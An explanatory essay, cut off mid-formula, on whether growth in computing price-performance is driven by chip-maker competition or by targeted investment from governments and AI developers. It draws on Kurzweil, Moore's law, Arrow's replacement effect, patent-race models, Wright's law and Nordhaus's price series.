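# What drives growth in computing power: competition among chip makers or targeted investment

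## The question and the quantities it concerns

The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially for decades, through several changes in the underlying hardware. People who study this growth disagree about what sustains it. Some credit commercial competition, in which chip makers keep improving their products to avoid losing customers to rivals. Others credit deliberate spending to get a particular kind of hardware, whether by a government, a group of firms or, in recent years, a company building AI. Many AI forecasters assume that the trend will continue, so their forecasts depend on one of these explanations even when they don't mention it.

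### The argument from competition

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave one of the boldest statements of the competition account in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the inflation-adjusted speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The curve rose through five kinds of machinery, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits, and in his figures it got steeper over time. When one kind of machinery neared its limits, engineers moved to another, driven, Kurzweil argued, by "the economic imperative of a competitive marketplace".

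Kurzweil gave the example of his own company, which sold speech recognition software. Each slightly smarter version was worth more to customers than the last. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current price, and the company couldn't give away the one before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed close in quality, while a few firms that failed to keep up went out of business. Kurzweil thought that millions of small advances like these, each with its own commercial reason, lead to ever more powerful and intelligent machines. To stop that, he wrote, people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition".

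Kurzweil's claim is weaker than it sounds. He was writing about all progress towards intelligent machines, of which cheaper chips are only a part. His condition is also extreme, because abolishing capitalism and all competition at once would change many things. The remark does not cover the milder case where markets continue but one seller dominates.

The essay also contains a small mathematical model, which is more use here than the slogan. Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the yearly spending on computation. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge builds up at a rate proportional to N times V, the amount of computing that people deploy. With a and b as constants:

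V = aW and dW/dt = bNV, so (1/V)(dV/dt) = abN

The last expression is the growth rate of computing per dollar, which depends on spending. If spending stays level, computing per dollar grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending itself grows exponentially, the percentage keeps rising, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The equations have no variable for the number of firms selling or for buyers' motives. Competition appears only in the surrounding prose, as the reason people keep spending. The model is therefore also consistent with the view that governments or AI companies supply the crucial money.

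In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gave a more technical reason for the trend: computing gets cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This helps explain why progress is possible, but not who pays for it.

### Goals, money and belief

Kurzweil's 2001 essay names Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, as an opponent. Isaac was trying to explain Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. He thought it was "a set of industry expectations and goals". Gordon Moore, who first described the pattern in 1965 and later co-founded Intel, came to a similar view. Paul van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, quotes his remark that the law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry". Mollick (2006) describes the loop that people usually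 have in mind, in which firms turn predictions from the law into production goals, and meeting the goals then seems to confirm the law.

The investor Peter Thiel objects to Kurzweil on more general grounds. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he thinks the future depends on what people decide to do, and rejects the picture of it as a film they watch while eating popcorn. In this literature, a singularity is a change in technology so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) recounts a talk in which Thiel argued that the only way to bet on one is to put money into whichever entity will trigger it, or into a proxy for that entity. An investor who believes this is paying for a particular outcome, and might keep paying through years when ordinary customers would not.

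The same history can support both explanations. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, Chris Mack, a specialist in lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), argues that nothing about the trend was inevitable. He credits hard work, ingenuity and the incentives of a free market, and says companies had to keep the law going or risk falling behind their competitors. But he also notes that in the early 1960s integrated circuits cost far more than hand-wired ones, and the only real customers were NASA and the US military. Competition may have sustained the trend after public money started it.

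Kevin Kelly takes a different view in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. He notes that these trends often begin before anyone notices them. The density of magnetic storage, for example, was already growing exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article. Kelly concludes that steady improvement comes from the physics of making things smaller, and that money, rivalry and regulation only affect its speed. He guesses that even a Soviet-style world would have had its own Moore's law, perhaps a slower one. The early start is evidence against the idea that industry targets created the trend, but not against competition or deliberate spending as causes, since both existed long before 1965.

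Two hypothetical events show how the views differ. In the first, AI companies stop investing. Someone who credits competition should expect computing per dollar to keep improving, because chip makers would still compete to supply phones, games consoles, laptops and ordinary data centres. Someone who credits targeted investment should expect the chips that AI uses to improve much more slowly, because few other buyers would pay for the next generation. Kurzweil's equations imply an intermediate outcome, in which growth slows in proportion to AI's share of all spending on computation.

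Suppose instead that AI investment continued but a single company made all the chips. If competition drives growth in computing power, progress should slow because customers could not switch to another supplier. If targeted investment drives it, progress could continue for as long as buyers or governments could specify what they wanted and pay for it. Kelly would expect the trend to continue in either case, but at a different rate.

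### Chips, and who buys them

A computer calculates with enormous numbers of transistors, each of which switches a current on or off. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries the transistors and the wiring between them. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round plate of silicon called a wafer, using light to print the circuit patterns, and then cut the wafer into individual chips.

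Moore's original argument was about cost. As Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum, adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, but only up to a point, because past it defects ruin too many chips. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components at this cheapest point would double every year for ten years, and in 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. For decades manufacturers also kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon roughly level, so packing in more transistors made each one cheaper. This stable cost per area isn't part of Moore's law, though people often talk as if it were.

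Few companies carry out every stage of making a chip. A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. The best-known foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry buys its printing machines and other equipment from more specialised firms. Some companies, including Intel and Samsung, both design and manufacture chips.

An AI accelerator is a chip used mainly to train or run AI models. Many accelerators are graphics processors, or GPUs, which were first developed for drawing images. Others are custom AI chips, which one large user designs or orders for itself, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Most of the powerful ones also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the accelerator and feed it data quickly. Separate manufacturers make this memory.

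Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes two ways accelerators reach their users. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell mainly to outside customers. Google and Amazon design their own chips, pay manufacturing partners to produce them, and use them internally or rent them out through the cloud. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers too. An AI developer may therefore buy accelerators, rent them from a cloud company that bought them, or rent chips that were never sold on the open market.

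Competition among chip makers can differ from one stage of this chain to the next. Half a dozen designers may compete hard for customers while all depending on one foundry or the same few memory suppliers.

### Performance, price-performance and total compute

Arguments about whether computing is speeding up often go wrong because people mean different things by "speeding up". Technical performance is how much calculation one chip can do in a second. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Total compute is all the computing power in use, or all that people buy in a given period.

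Moore's law describes the number of transistors, so it doesn't directly measure any of these. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) points out that "nobody buys transistors" and that customers buy computation and storage instead. Kurzweil's curves therefore show price-performance. Technical performance can grow much faster than price-performance when chips also get more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 accelerator delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100, but Epoch AI estimates that it costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

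An identity connects price-performance to total compute:

total compute bought in a period = spending × price-performance

In a hypothetical year, buyers spend $10 billion on chips that cost $1,000 each and do 100,000 units of work a second. Each dollar buys 100 units, and the year's purchases total 1 trillion units. The next year, buyers spend $20 billion on new chips that cost $2,000 each and do 300,000 units. Performance per chip has tripled, but price-performance has risen only by half, to 150 units per dollar. Total compute purchased has also tripled, to 3 trillion units, because spending doubled and price-performance rose by half (2 × 1.5 = 3). Most of that increase came from the bigger budget, though a reader who saw only the final total might credit all of it to the engineers.

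Spending and price-performance can move separately. In Epoch AI's estimates, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, while price-performance was nearly flat.

Price-performance also depends on what the seller charges. If a company halves the price of a chip, price-performance doubles even though the design hasn't changed. This matters for questions about monopoly, because a dominant seller can make computing more expensive by raising its profit margin while still improving its designs as fast as it can. It could also make computing cheaper by cutting its margin while its designs improve more slowly. Margins complicate comparisons between companies too. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin, but counts Google's and Amazon's at roughly what they pay their manufacturing partners. It warns that this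 makes the custom chips look like better value than they are.

The identity as written covers purchases in a period. The total in use also includes earlier purchases, minus chips that have worn out or been retired. Kurzweil skips this step in arriving at 2045 as the date of the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument in his 2005 book using the same identity: about $10¹² of yearly spending, at 10¹⁷ calculations per second for every $1,000, gives 10²⁶ calculations per second of new hardware each year in the early 2030s. Kurzweil compares one year's new hardware with the capacity of all living human brains, although the natural comparison would be with all the hardware in existence. AI Impacts considers the gap minor if hardware lasts only a few years. More importantly here, his forecast depends on both spending of a trillion dollars a year and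 falling prices.

### Where competition and targeted investment overlap

Commercial competition here means rivalry among firms that sell chips or computers to any buyer, with nobody outside the market setting a technical goal. Targeted investment means money that a government, a consortium or an AI developer spends to get a particular kind of hardware or capability.

Competition among chip makers and targeted investment can both be present or both be absent. A defence ministry can invite rival firms to bid for a chip it has specified, and a monopolist can sell a general-purpose chip to anyone. An AI company's purchases often involve both. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on accelerators to train a particular model. The spending is targeted because it has a chosen purpose, but if the developer picked Nvidia over AMD on speed and price, it also rewards Nvidia for competing successfully.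 Spending is more targeted when Google designs a TPU for its own models, because Google decides what gets built. Even then, the TPU may push Nvidia to improve faster or charge less.

Answering the question takes more than adding up what AI companies spend. One would also need to know whether ordinary buyers would have paid for the same hardware a little later, and whether the same spending would have produced as much progress with only one seller.

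All the available evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun the twentieth century with one chip maker or without a defence budget. Economic theory can show whether losing rivals should speed up or slow down innovation under stated assumptions, but not how large the effect would be for chips. Long series of prices and performance show how fast computing got cheaper and when the pace changed. They can't identify the cause by themselves, because several possible causes changed over the same decades.

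Some economists try to estimate what would have happened if one thing, such as the number of rivals, had been different. They may build a model of the industry and remove a firm from it, but the answer then depends on how well the model captures the way firms behave. Or they may study a time when a market gained or lost competitors, though other things usually change too. Kelly describes one such episode in The Technium. From 1956 to 1991 IBM, which owned the patents and earned comfortable margins, improved the density of its disk drives by about 25% a year. Smaller rivals appeared in the 1980s and improved faster, and in 1990 IBM ordered its engineers to reach 60%. Research spending then rose at IBM and at its competitors. Competition probably did speed up progress, but because the rivals and the extra money arrived together, we can't tell from this episode what IBM would have achieved with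 the bigger budget and no rivals.

Histories of government programmes can establish that public money preceded a useful technology, but it is much harder to show that private firms wouldn't have developed it anyway. Growth accounting uses the identity above to divide the growth of total compute between spending and price-performance. The arithmetic is exact, but it treats the two as separate. If heavy spending pays for the research that makes the next chip cheaper, some of the gain in price-performance should be attributed to spending. Detailed figures on prices and margins exist for today's AI chip market, but they cover only a few years, and there is no second market without a dominant seller to compare it with.

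## What economic theory predicts about rivalry, monopoly and innovation

Economists have argued since at least the 1940s about whether a firm innovates more when it has rivals. In most of their models, a firm compares the profit it would earn with a new product to the profit it would earn without one, and pays for the research if the difference is bigger than the cost. Economists disagree about how rivals change those two profits. The standard models also leave out that chips last for years and that the factories that make them are enormously expensive.

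### The replacement effect

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what the same cost-cutting invention would earn in two industries. In one, many firms sell the product at cost, and the inventor charges them a royalty for using the new method. In the other, a single firm makes the product and nobody else can enter or invent. That firm already earns a profit, so the invention is worth only the profit it adds. Economists later named this the replacement effect, because the new profit partly replaces the old one.

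A hypothetical chip shows the size of the effect. It costs $400 to make, and an invention requiring $1 billion of research would cut that to $200. Nobody would buy the chip at $1,000, but each $100 off the price would sell another million over the life of the design.

A monopolist selling the old chip maximizes its profit by charging $700. It sells 3 million chips and earns $300 on each, for a total of $900 million. With the cheaper method, it would lower the price to $600, sell 4 million chips and earn $1.6 billion. The invention would add $700 million in profit, which is less than the research costs, so the monopolist doesn't do the research.

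If many firms make the old chip, competition holds the price at $400 and buyers purchase 6 million chips. An inventor can charge these firms a royalty of just under $200 a chip, because they would use the old method if it were any higher. The royalty brings in about $1.2 billion, so the research is worth doing.

Arrow proved that the reward for an invention is always larger in the competitive industry, provided that demand behaves in the usual way. For very small improvements, the ratio of the two rewards equals the ratio of outputs, which is two to one here because the competitive industry sells twice as many chips. For an invention so large that even a monopolist would price the new product below the old cost, the difference between the rewards equals the monopolist's entire old profit.

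Manufacturing can improve a great deal without lowering the price customers pay. In the competitive industry, the price stays at about $400 after the invention because the royalty absorbs the saving for as long as the patent lasts. Price-performance therefore doesn't improve during that time. A monopolist that adopted the new method would cut its price, but only from $700 to $600.

Arrow's result depends on his definition of monopoly as a market that nobody else can enter. He saw it as closer to competition when a firm had only a temporary lead and newcomers could challenge it with their own inventions. He also assumed that inventors can collect their royalties, and accepted that a monopolist might be better at keeping the gains from its research.

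He also thought that even a competitive industry would spend too little on research, because research is risky and other firms can use the results without paying. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, and concluded that governments or other non-profit bodies would have to fund some of it. Economists usually cite the paper in favour of competition, but it is also an argument for targeted investment.

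The ranking can change when the invention is a better product instead of a cheaper way to make the old one. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist selling both the old and the new product can have a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer who must compete with the old product's seller. One reason is that the monopolist sets both prices, while the newcomer's rival can respond by cutting the price of the old product. New chips usually sell alongside the previous generation, so this case may fit the industry better than Arrow's.

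### Large firms and threatened firms

Twenty years before Arrow wrote, Joseph Schumpeter defended large firms in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Carl Shapiro, an economist at Berkeley, quotes his "shocking suspicion" that big business had done more to raise living standards than to hold them down. Schumpeter thought that large firms in markets with few sellers could finance research that small competitors could not. Arrow partly agreed, because a company running many projects, each small relative to its revenue, can absorb the failures and so insure itself.

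Copying further strengthens Schumpeter's case. If rival manufacturers in the example could imitate the new method within weeks, the inventor would collect almost no royalty, and nobody in the competitive industry would pay for the research. The monopolist would still gain $700 million, so it would go ahead with the research at a cost of $500 million.

Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, reviewed the later models and found that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor gets exclusive rights, but generally weakens it, with important exceptions, when several firms can use similar inventions. Chip design probably falls between these two cases, because a patent may protect one technique without stopping a rival from designing another chip for the same job.

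Arrow also assumes that nobody else can make the invention. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that faces this threat, and found that it would choose to invent, even with the same profits and research cost. If an outsider patents the cheaper chip, it can sell at just under $400, a price the monopolist can match only at a loss. The outsider then sells 6 million chips and earns about $1.2 billion. Since that covers the research, the monopolist has to expect an outsider to make the invention if it doesn't, and it would then lose its old $900 million profit. By inventing first, it earns $1.6 billion, or $600 million after the research.

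| Who is deciding | Profit if it doesn't invent | Profit if it invents, before research costs | Gain, to compare with $1 billion of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist that nobody can challenge | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Inventor licensing to a competitive industry | 0 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Outsider challenging the monopolist | 0 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
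| Monopolist facing that outsider | 0 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

The monopolist can also outbid the outsider for the patent. It would spend up to $1.6 billion, against the outsider's $1.2 billion, because an outsider who wins still has to price below $400 to keep the old chip out of the market. According to Salant (1982) in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, their thesis is that even a monopolist that is bad at research can outspend better rivals and patent first. In this example, the monopolist could waste almost a quarter of its budget and still win.

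Salant objected that this works only if nobody can sell a patent after winning it. Otherwise the better researcher should win the race and sell the patent to the monopolist, to whom it is worth more, so the monopoly still survives.

A more serious problem for the argument is that Gilbert and Newbery's main result assumes research produces an invention predictably. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, let success depend partly on luck. The monopolist then keeps its old profit until somebody succeeds, so its own research tends to end that profit sooner, while an outsider has no such profit to lose. For a big enough invention, the outsider spends more on research and is more likely to succeed first. Chip research is uncertain enough that this version probably fits it better.

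A firm doesn't always need to make fast progress to keep a rival out. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, in some models without uncertainty, a firm with a tiny lead can behave like a monopolist and still discourage its competitor. A firm may also develop a patent only to deter entry and never use it, which does not increase the amount of computing a dollar buys. Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) trace the idea of this "sleeping patent" to Gilbert and Newbery.

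Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert modelled an economy over time and found that progress was inefficiently slow under a pure monopoly, but that competition for patents could make it too fast if the economy had enough resources. Progress is too fast in this sense when society would have done better to spend some of the research money on other things, which isn't a drawback if the only goal is faster chips.

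In later slides for ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, Gilbert weighed the replacement effect against pre-emption and a monopolist's ability to keep its gains. He asked whether competition law should presume that monopoly harms innovation, and answered "Probably yes".

### The inverted U

Competition might increase innovation up to a point and reduce it after that. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found this pattern in data on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how low an industry's average profit was as a share of sales, after subtracting the cost of capital. Patenting peaked near the median industry, where this profit was about 5% of sales.

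Innovation can also change competition, since a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that had altered competition for reasons other than innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market. The relationship between competition and innovation kept much the same shape.

Their explanation uses an industry of two firms. When the firms are level in technology and collude, neither gains much by getting ahead. Stronger competition reduces the profit they make while level, so a lead becomes more attractive. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. When one firm is already a step ahead, stronger competition discourages the other from trying to catch up. The laggard earns nothing now, and if it caught up, it would only share profits that competition has reduced. Aghion and colleagues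 call this the Schumpeterian effect.

The inverted U arises because competition affects how much of the time an industry's firms are level and how much of the time one is ahead. When competition is weak, level firms have little incentive to get ahead, so most industries are level and would innovate more if competition increased. When competition is strong, level firms innovate quickly to get ahead, and laggards are slow to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition reduces innovation.

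These findings apply to chips only with caution. The leader in the model never does research, because Aghion and colleagues assumed that whenever it moved ahead again, the follower would automatically copy its previous technology. A leader whose rivals struggle to copy it might behave differently. The model also always has two firms, and competition varies only in how far they collude, so it doesn't cover what happens when one of them disappears. Taken at face value, the estimates place a chip maker with profits far above 5% of sales on the side of the curve where more competition increases innovation. But they are averages across British industries, and they measure patents rather than cheaper computing.

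### Chips that last and factories that cost more

The models so far leave out the fact that chips last for years, so customers who already own one need a reason to buy another. Suppose a customer values each unit of speed at $10 and owns a 100-unit chip. If she has no extra work to run, a second copy is worth nothing to her, but replacing her chip with a 150-unit one is worth $500 because it adds 50 units of speed. A monopolist that has already sold to everyone is therefore competing with its own earlier chips, and its sales dwindle when it stops making better ones.

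This gives a monopolist some reason to innovate without any rival, but a weaker one than it first appears. If the firm rented out the 100-unit chip for $1,000 over its life, a 150-unit replacement would also let it charge $500 more, so a firm that cares only about profit weighs the same $500 against the cost of research whether it rents or sells. But without a new chip, a firm that rents keeps collecting $1,000 while one that sells collects nothing, which matters if it has factories and engineers to pay for. The pressure to innovate is also weaker during a data-centre boom, because many customers want additional chips and will buy the existing design.

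Rivals may reduce the reward here. If two firms both release a 150-unit chip, they will undercut each other and neither will collect the full $500. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, note that accounting for product durability and other effects over time can change economists' view of what competition does. Economists' estimates for Intel and AMD rely on this mechanism.

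The cost of factories limits how many firms can compete. Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Gordon Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, according to the blog Conversable Economist. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Why Chipmaking Defies Old Antitrust Rules*, puts the cost of a leading factory at $10–20 billion and of one of the newest lithography machines at more than $400 million. A company has to commit this money years before it knows how well the process will work or how many chips customers will want.

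Suppose the makers of one generation of chips together earn $60 billion above their running costs, and each must first spend $15 billion on a factory. At most four firms can recover that cost, and fewer if rivalry pushes prices down. Eight years later, if Rock's law holds, a factory costs $60 billion. The industry can then support only one firm if it still earns $60 billion, but up to four if its earnings have also quadrupled. Heavy spending by AI developers could therefore keep competition among manufacturers from disappearing, so competition and investment are not fully independent explanations of growth in computing power.

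Rock's law limits chip designers much less, because dozens of them can share one foundry's factories.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which argues against antitrust action here, thinks that concentration in manufacturing is a misleading sign of weak competition. It argues that the leader can lose its position with each new generation of chips, as Intel did to TSMC after having trouble with one generation of its manufacturing process. If so, Arrow would have called the industry nearly competitive. But rising costs reduce the number of possible challengers, and a leader with no challengers would have little to fear. The Center's own examples, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, were all already very large companies.

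### Cumulative output or the calendar

Whether extra spending speeds progress depends partly on where cost reductions come from. If manufacturers learn by making chips, a big order makes later chips cheaper. If costs fall because of advances elsewhere, the buyer gets more chips this year, but next year's chips cost the same as they would have without the order.

Wright's law describes the first possibility. It takes its name from Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production in 1936. Let Y be the cost of a unit, X the number produced so far, a the cost of the first unit, and b a negative number:

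Y = aXᵇ

Every doubling of cumulative output, X, multiplies the cost per chip by 2ᵇ. With b = −0.32, that is about 0.8, so cost falls by about 20% with each doubling. A chip that costs $100 after the factory has made 1 million will cost $80 after 2 million and $64 after 4 million. If the factory makes a million chips a year, the first reduction takes one year and the second takes two. If a large customer's orders double the factory's annual output, each reduction takes half as long.

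Under a pure time trend, the cost of a chip might fall by 20% a year, so a $100 chip would cost $80 next year whether the factory makes one million or ten million.

These two explanations are hard to tell apart. When output grows exponentially, cumulative output doubles at regular intervals, so Wright's law also produces a steady percentage fall in cost every year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both on 51 products and technologies and found that they forecast about equally well, largely for this reason. The choice between them still matters when deciding how much to spend, because Wright's law can predict the effect of a larger order only if experience causes costs to fall. Causation may also run the other way, with lower prices leading customers to buy more.

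The 20% fall in Wright's aircraft figures was for labour. The cost of raw materials fell by only about 5% per doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). Chip factories spend so much on equipment that the labour figure is a poor guide to their costs.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used US military production in the Second World War to separate the effects of experience from those of time. The military ordered what it needed largely regardless of price, and output rose quickly before falling again, so experience and time were less closely correlated than usual. Production of one Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours needed for each car kept falling.

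The researchers collected 152 monthly series on the labour needed to build ships, aircraft and vehicles, costs at an early and a later date for more than 500 military products, and price indices for military contracts. They then estimated how much of each decline was associated with cumulative output and how much with time alone. Time accounted for about 33% of the fall in labour, 60% of the fall in product costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices. Their estimates imply that, after allowing for time, each doubling of cumulative output cut labour by about 14%, product costs by about 4% and contract prices by about 7%.

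Large orders probably make products cheaper, but by less than Wright's law alone would suggest. The contract figures are fragile because the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues allowed each category its own time trend, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. They also had no monthly data on research spending for each product, so wartime research may explain some of the apparent effect of experience or the passage of time.

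Chips differ from these products because progress in computing depends on replacing one design with another, whereas American factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of memory chips by Irwin and Klenow, who found that experience carried over from one generation to the next in only two of the seven generations they examined. Making millions of today's chip may therefore do little to lower the cost of the next one, unless the sales pay for the research behind it.

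Irwin and Klenow also found that memory-chip makers learned a good deal from each other's production, even across borders. Under Wright's law, whether a monopolist has lower costs than competing firms therefore depends on how much those firms learn from each other. In the earlier example, a monopolist sold 3 million of the old chip and a competitive industry sold 6 million. If six equal firms each made 1 million chips and learned only from their own production, the monopolist would have three times the experience of any of them, and lower costs. If each firm learned from all 6 million, the competitive industry would be one doubling of cumulative output ahead of the monopolist.

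### When a monopoly changes the pace

Monopoly should slow progress most when nobody else can enter the market and the existing chip is very profitable. The monopolist has less reason to improve its chips if customers rent them, or if enough customers want additional chips that it can keep selling an old design. High prices slow progress further where experience spreads between firms, because firms produce fewer chips and all of them learn less.

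A monopoly could speed progress where rivals would quickly copy an invention or compete away the profit from it. It could also do so where a new factory costs too much for several firms to each recover the expense, or where a manufacturer learns only from its own output. A monopolist is also under some pressure to improve its chips when customers already own good ones. It may also hurry if it expects an outsider to invent first, although the cause is then the possibility of competition.

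In other cases the number of sellers would make little difference to the pace of improvement. If a chip designer's progress comes mainly from better manufacturing equipment, and the equipment makers would develop it anyway, a monopoly in design won't slow that part of the improvement. It will still raise the price of the same chip, from $400 to $700 in the example. If a monopolist charged 75% more in every generation, price-performance would be lower throughout but would grow at the same rate.

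A determined buyer can also make up for a lack of rivals. Inventing would have cost Arrow's safe monopolist only $300 million more than it gained, so a government or AI developer could change its decision by contributing slightly more than that to the research. The buyer then has to know what to ask for and make sure it gets it. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch explained that before World War II, companies competing to sell aircraft to the US Army Air Corps built prototypes at their own expense, and the best one won a production contract. By the early 1960s, development had become so expensive that the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and then paid that company's costs. Hitch thought that this removed a powerful incentive, and that the Air Force had to supervise its suppliers more closely partly because they no longer had competitors.

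## What prices, performance and research effort show over time

People have interpreted the long-term records of computing prices and performance very differently, partly because it is hard to measure the price of a product that changes every year.

### Computing costs since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled one of the longest series of computing prices and speeds, covering 253 devices from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. On his scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has a speed of one. His cost of a computation includes owning and running the machine.

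No single test suits both a mechanical adding machine and a modern PC. Nordhaus used addition speed for the early devices and increasingly complex tests for later ones, then linked the results into one index. Errors could build up at each link, so a colleague checked the index by having an ordinary Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The Dell was about 470 billion times as fast as a person. The index figure was 410 billion, which is close for a comparison that spans 150 years.

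Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War began. Before the 1940s, computing improved by around 3% a year, roughly as fast as the economy. Nordhaus's best estimate for when the trend changed is 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data almost as well. The pace then varied considerably from decade to decade.

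| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of a computation (converted from Nordhaus's logarithmic rates) | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The jump after 1985 is too large to be due to chance. The earlier slowdown, which Nordhaus couldn't explain, is less certain, and another of his calculations places it in the 1960s and 1970s.

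Computing, like the magnetic storage that Kelly describes, was improving fast long before Moore's 1965 article. Wartime military spending may have started the trend in 1944, but engineers were also replacing mechanical parts and relays with electronics in those years, and cost data can't show how much longer that change would have taken in peacetime. The early data are also limited, since Nordhaus considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies he found from before 1940.

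### The dispute over exponential growth

In 2001, Kurzweil described much the same history as a smooth curve that gets steeper over time. But in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that neither Moore's law nor its popular versions had ever been valid.

Tuomi mainly disputed the claim that computing power doubles every 18 months. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,250 transistors. If the number had doubled every 18 months, a chip in 2000 would have had almost 1.5 billion, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million. The pace also varied. Tuomi estimated that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after Intel introduced its 80386 processors, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Counts then rose sharply, largely because Intel moved memory from separate chips onto the processor itself. One Celeron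 processor released in 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with added memory, released a couple of months later, had 19 million.

These figures are a good argument against an 18-month doubling time but a weak one against exponential growth. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 to 42 million in 29 years, an average doubling time of almost exactly two years, which is the rate Moore predicted in 1975. At exactly that rate, the Pentium 4 would have had 52 million transistors, a modest difference after almost 19,000-fold growth.

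Tuomi's case on prices rests partly on an arithmetic mistake. He cites estimates by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues that desktop computer prices, corrected for quality, fell 41% a year in the late 1990s, and concludes that they halved every 24 months. But 24 months is the doubling time for something that grows 41% a year. A price that falls 41% a year halves in about 16 months, slightly faster than the popular 18-month rule he disputed. Between 1976 and 1989, prices fell 18% a year, which gives a halving time of 42 months instead of his 50. He was therefore right that the 18-month rule failed in that period.

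His claim that prices fell irregularly is better supported. An index of memory chip prices dropped by about 41% a year in the late 1970s but only 19% a year between 1986 and 1996. Microprocessor prices fell 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995. This unevenness is also a problem for Kurzweil. In Nordhaus's figures, computing got cheaper faster in 1945–55 than in any of the next three decades, so the rate of improvement didn't rise steadily. Exponential growth describes the whole period since the war fairly well, but it is a poor guide to any particular five or ten years.

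Tuomi also thought that chip makers kept producing more than their existing customers wanted, and that each time a new market absorbed the surplus. The first were calculators and digital clocks, followed by minicomputers and mainframes, then PCs, and later the web. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce of Fairchild, an early chip company, promised to sell chips for far less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to drop soon. Many new firms entered the industry and forced prices down, while heavy research spending advanced the technology faster than demand alone would have. In this account, competition and investment both mattered, but few investors knew in advance who would buy the chips.

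### How economists correct prices for quality

By Tuomi's figures, the typical desktop computer cost about as much in 1999 as in 1978, though the 1999 computer did far more. To compare them, economists use a quality-adjusted price index, which estimates how the price of a fixed level of quality changed. The two common methods of building such an index can give very different results.

A matched-model index compares each product's price with its own earlier price. Suppose a chip sells for $300. The next year its maker launches one that is 50% faster, also for $300, and cuts the old chip to $200. The index follows the old chip and records a fall of one third. This is correct because someone who buys the new chip also pays one third less for each unit of speed.

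If the maker instead leaves the old chip at $300, buyers of the new chip get the same deal as in the first case. But a matched-model index records no fall, because the old chip's price hasn't changed.

A hedonic index avoids this problem by estimating how price depends on a product's features. In a simple version, speed is the only feature:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d

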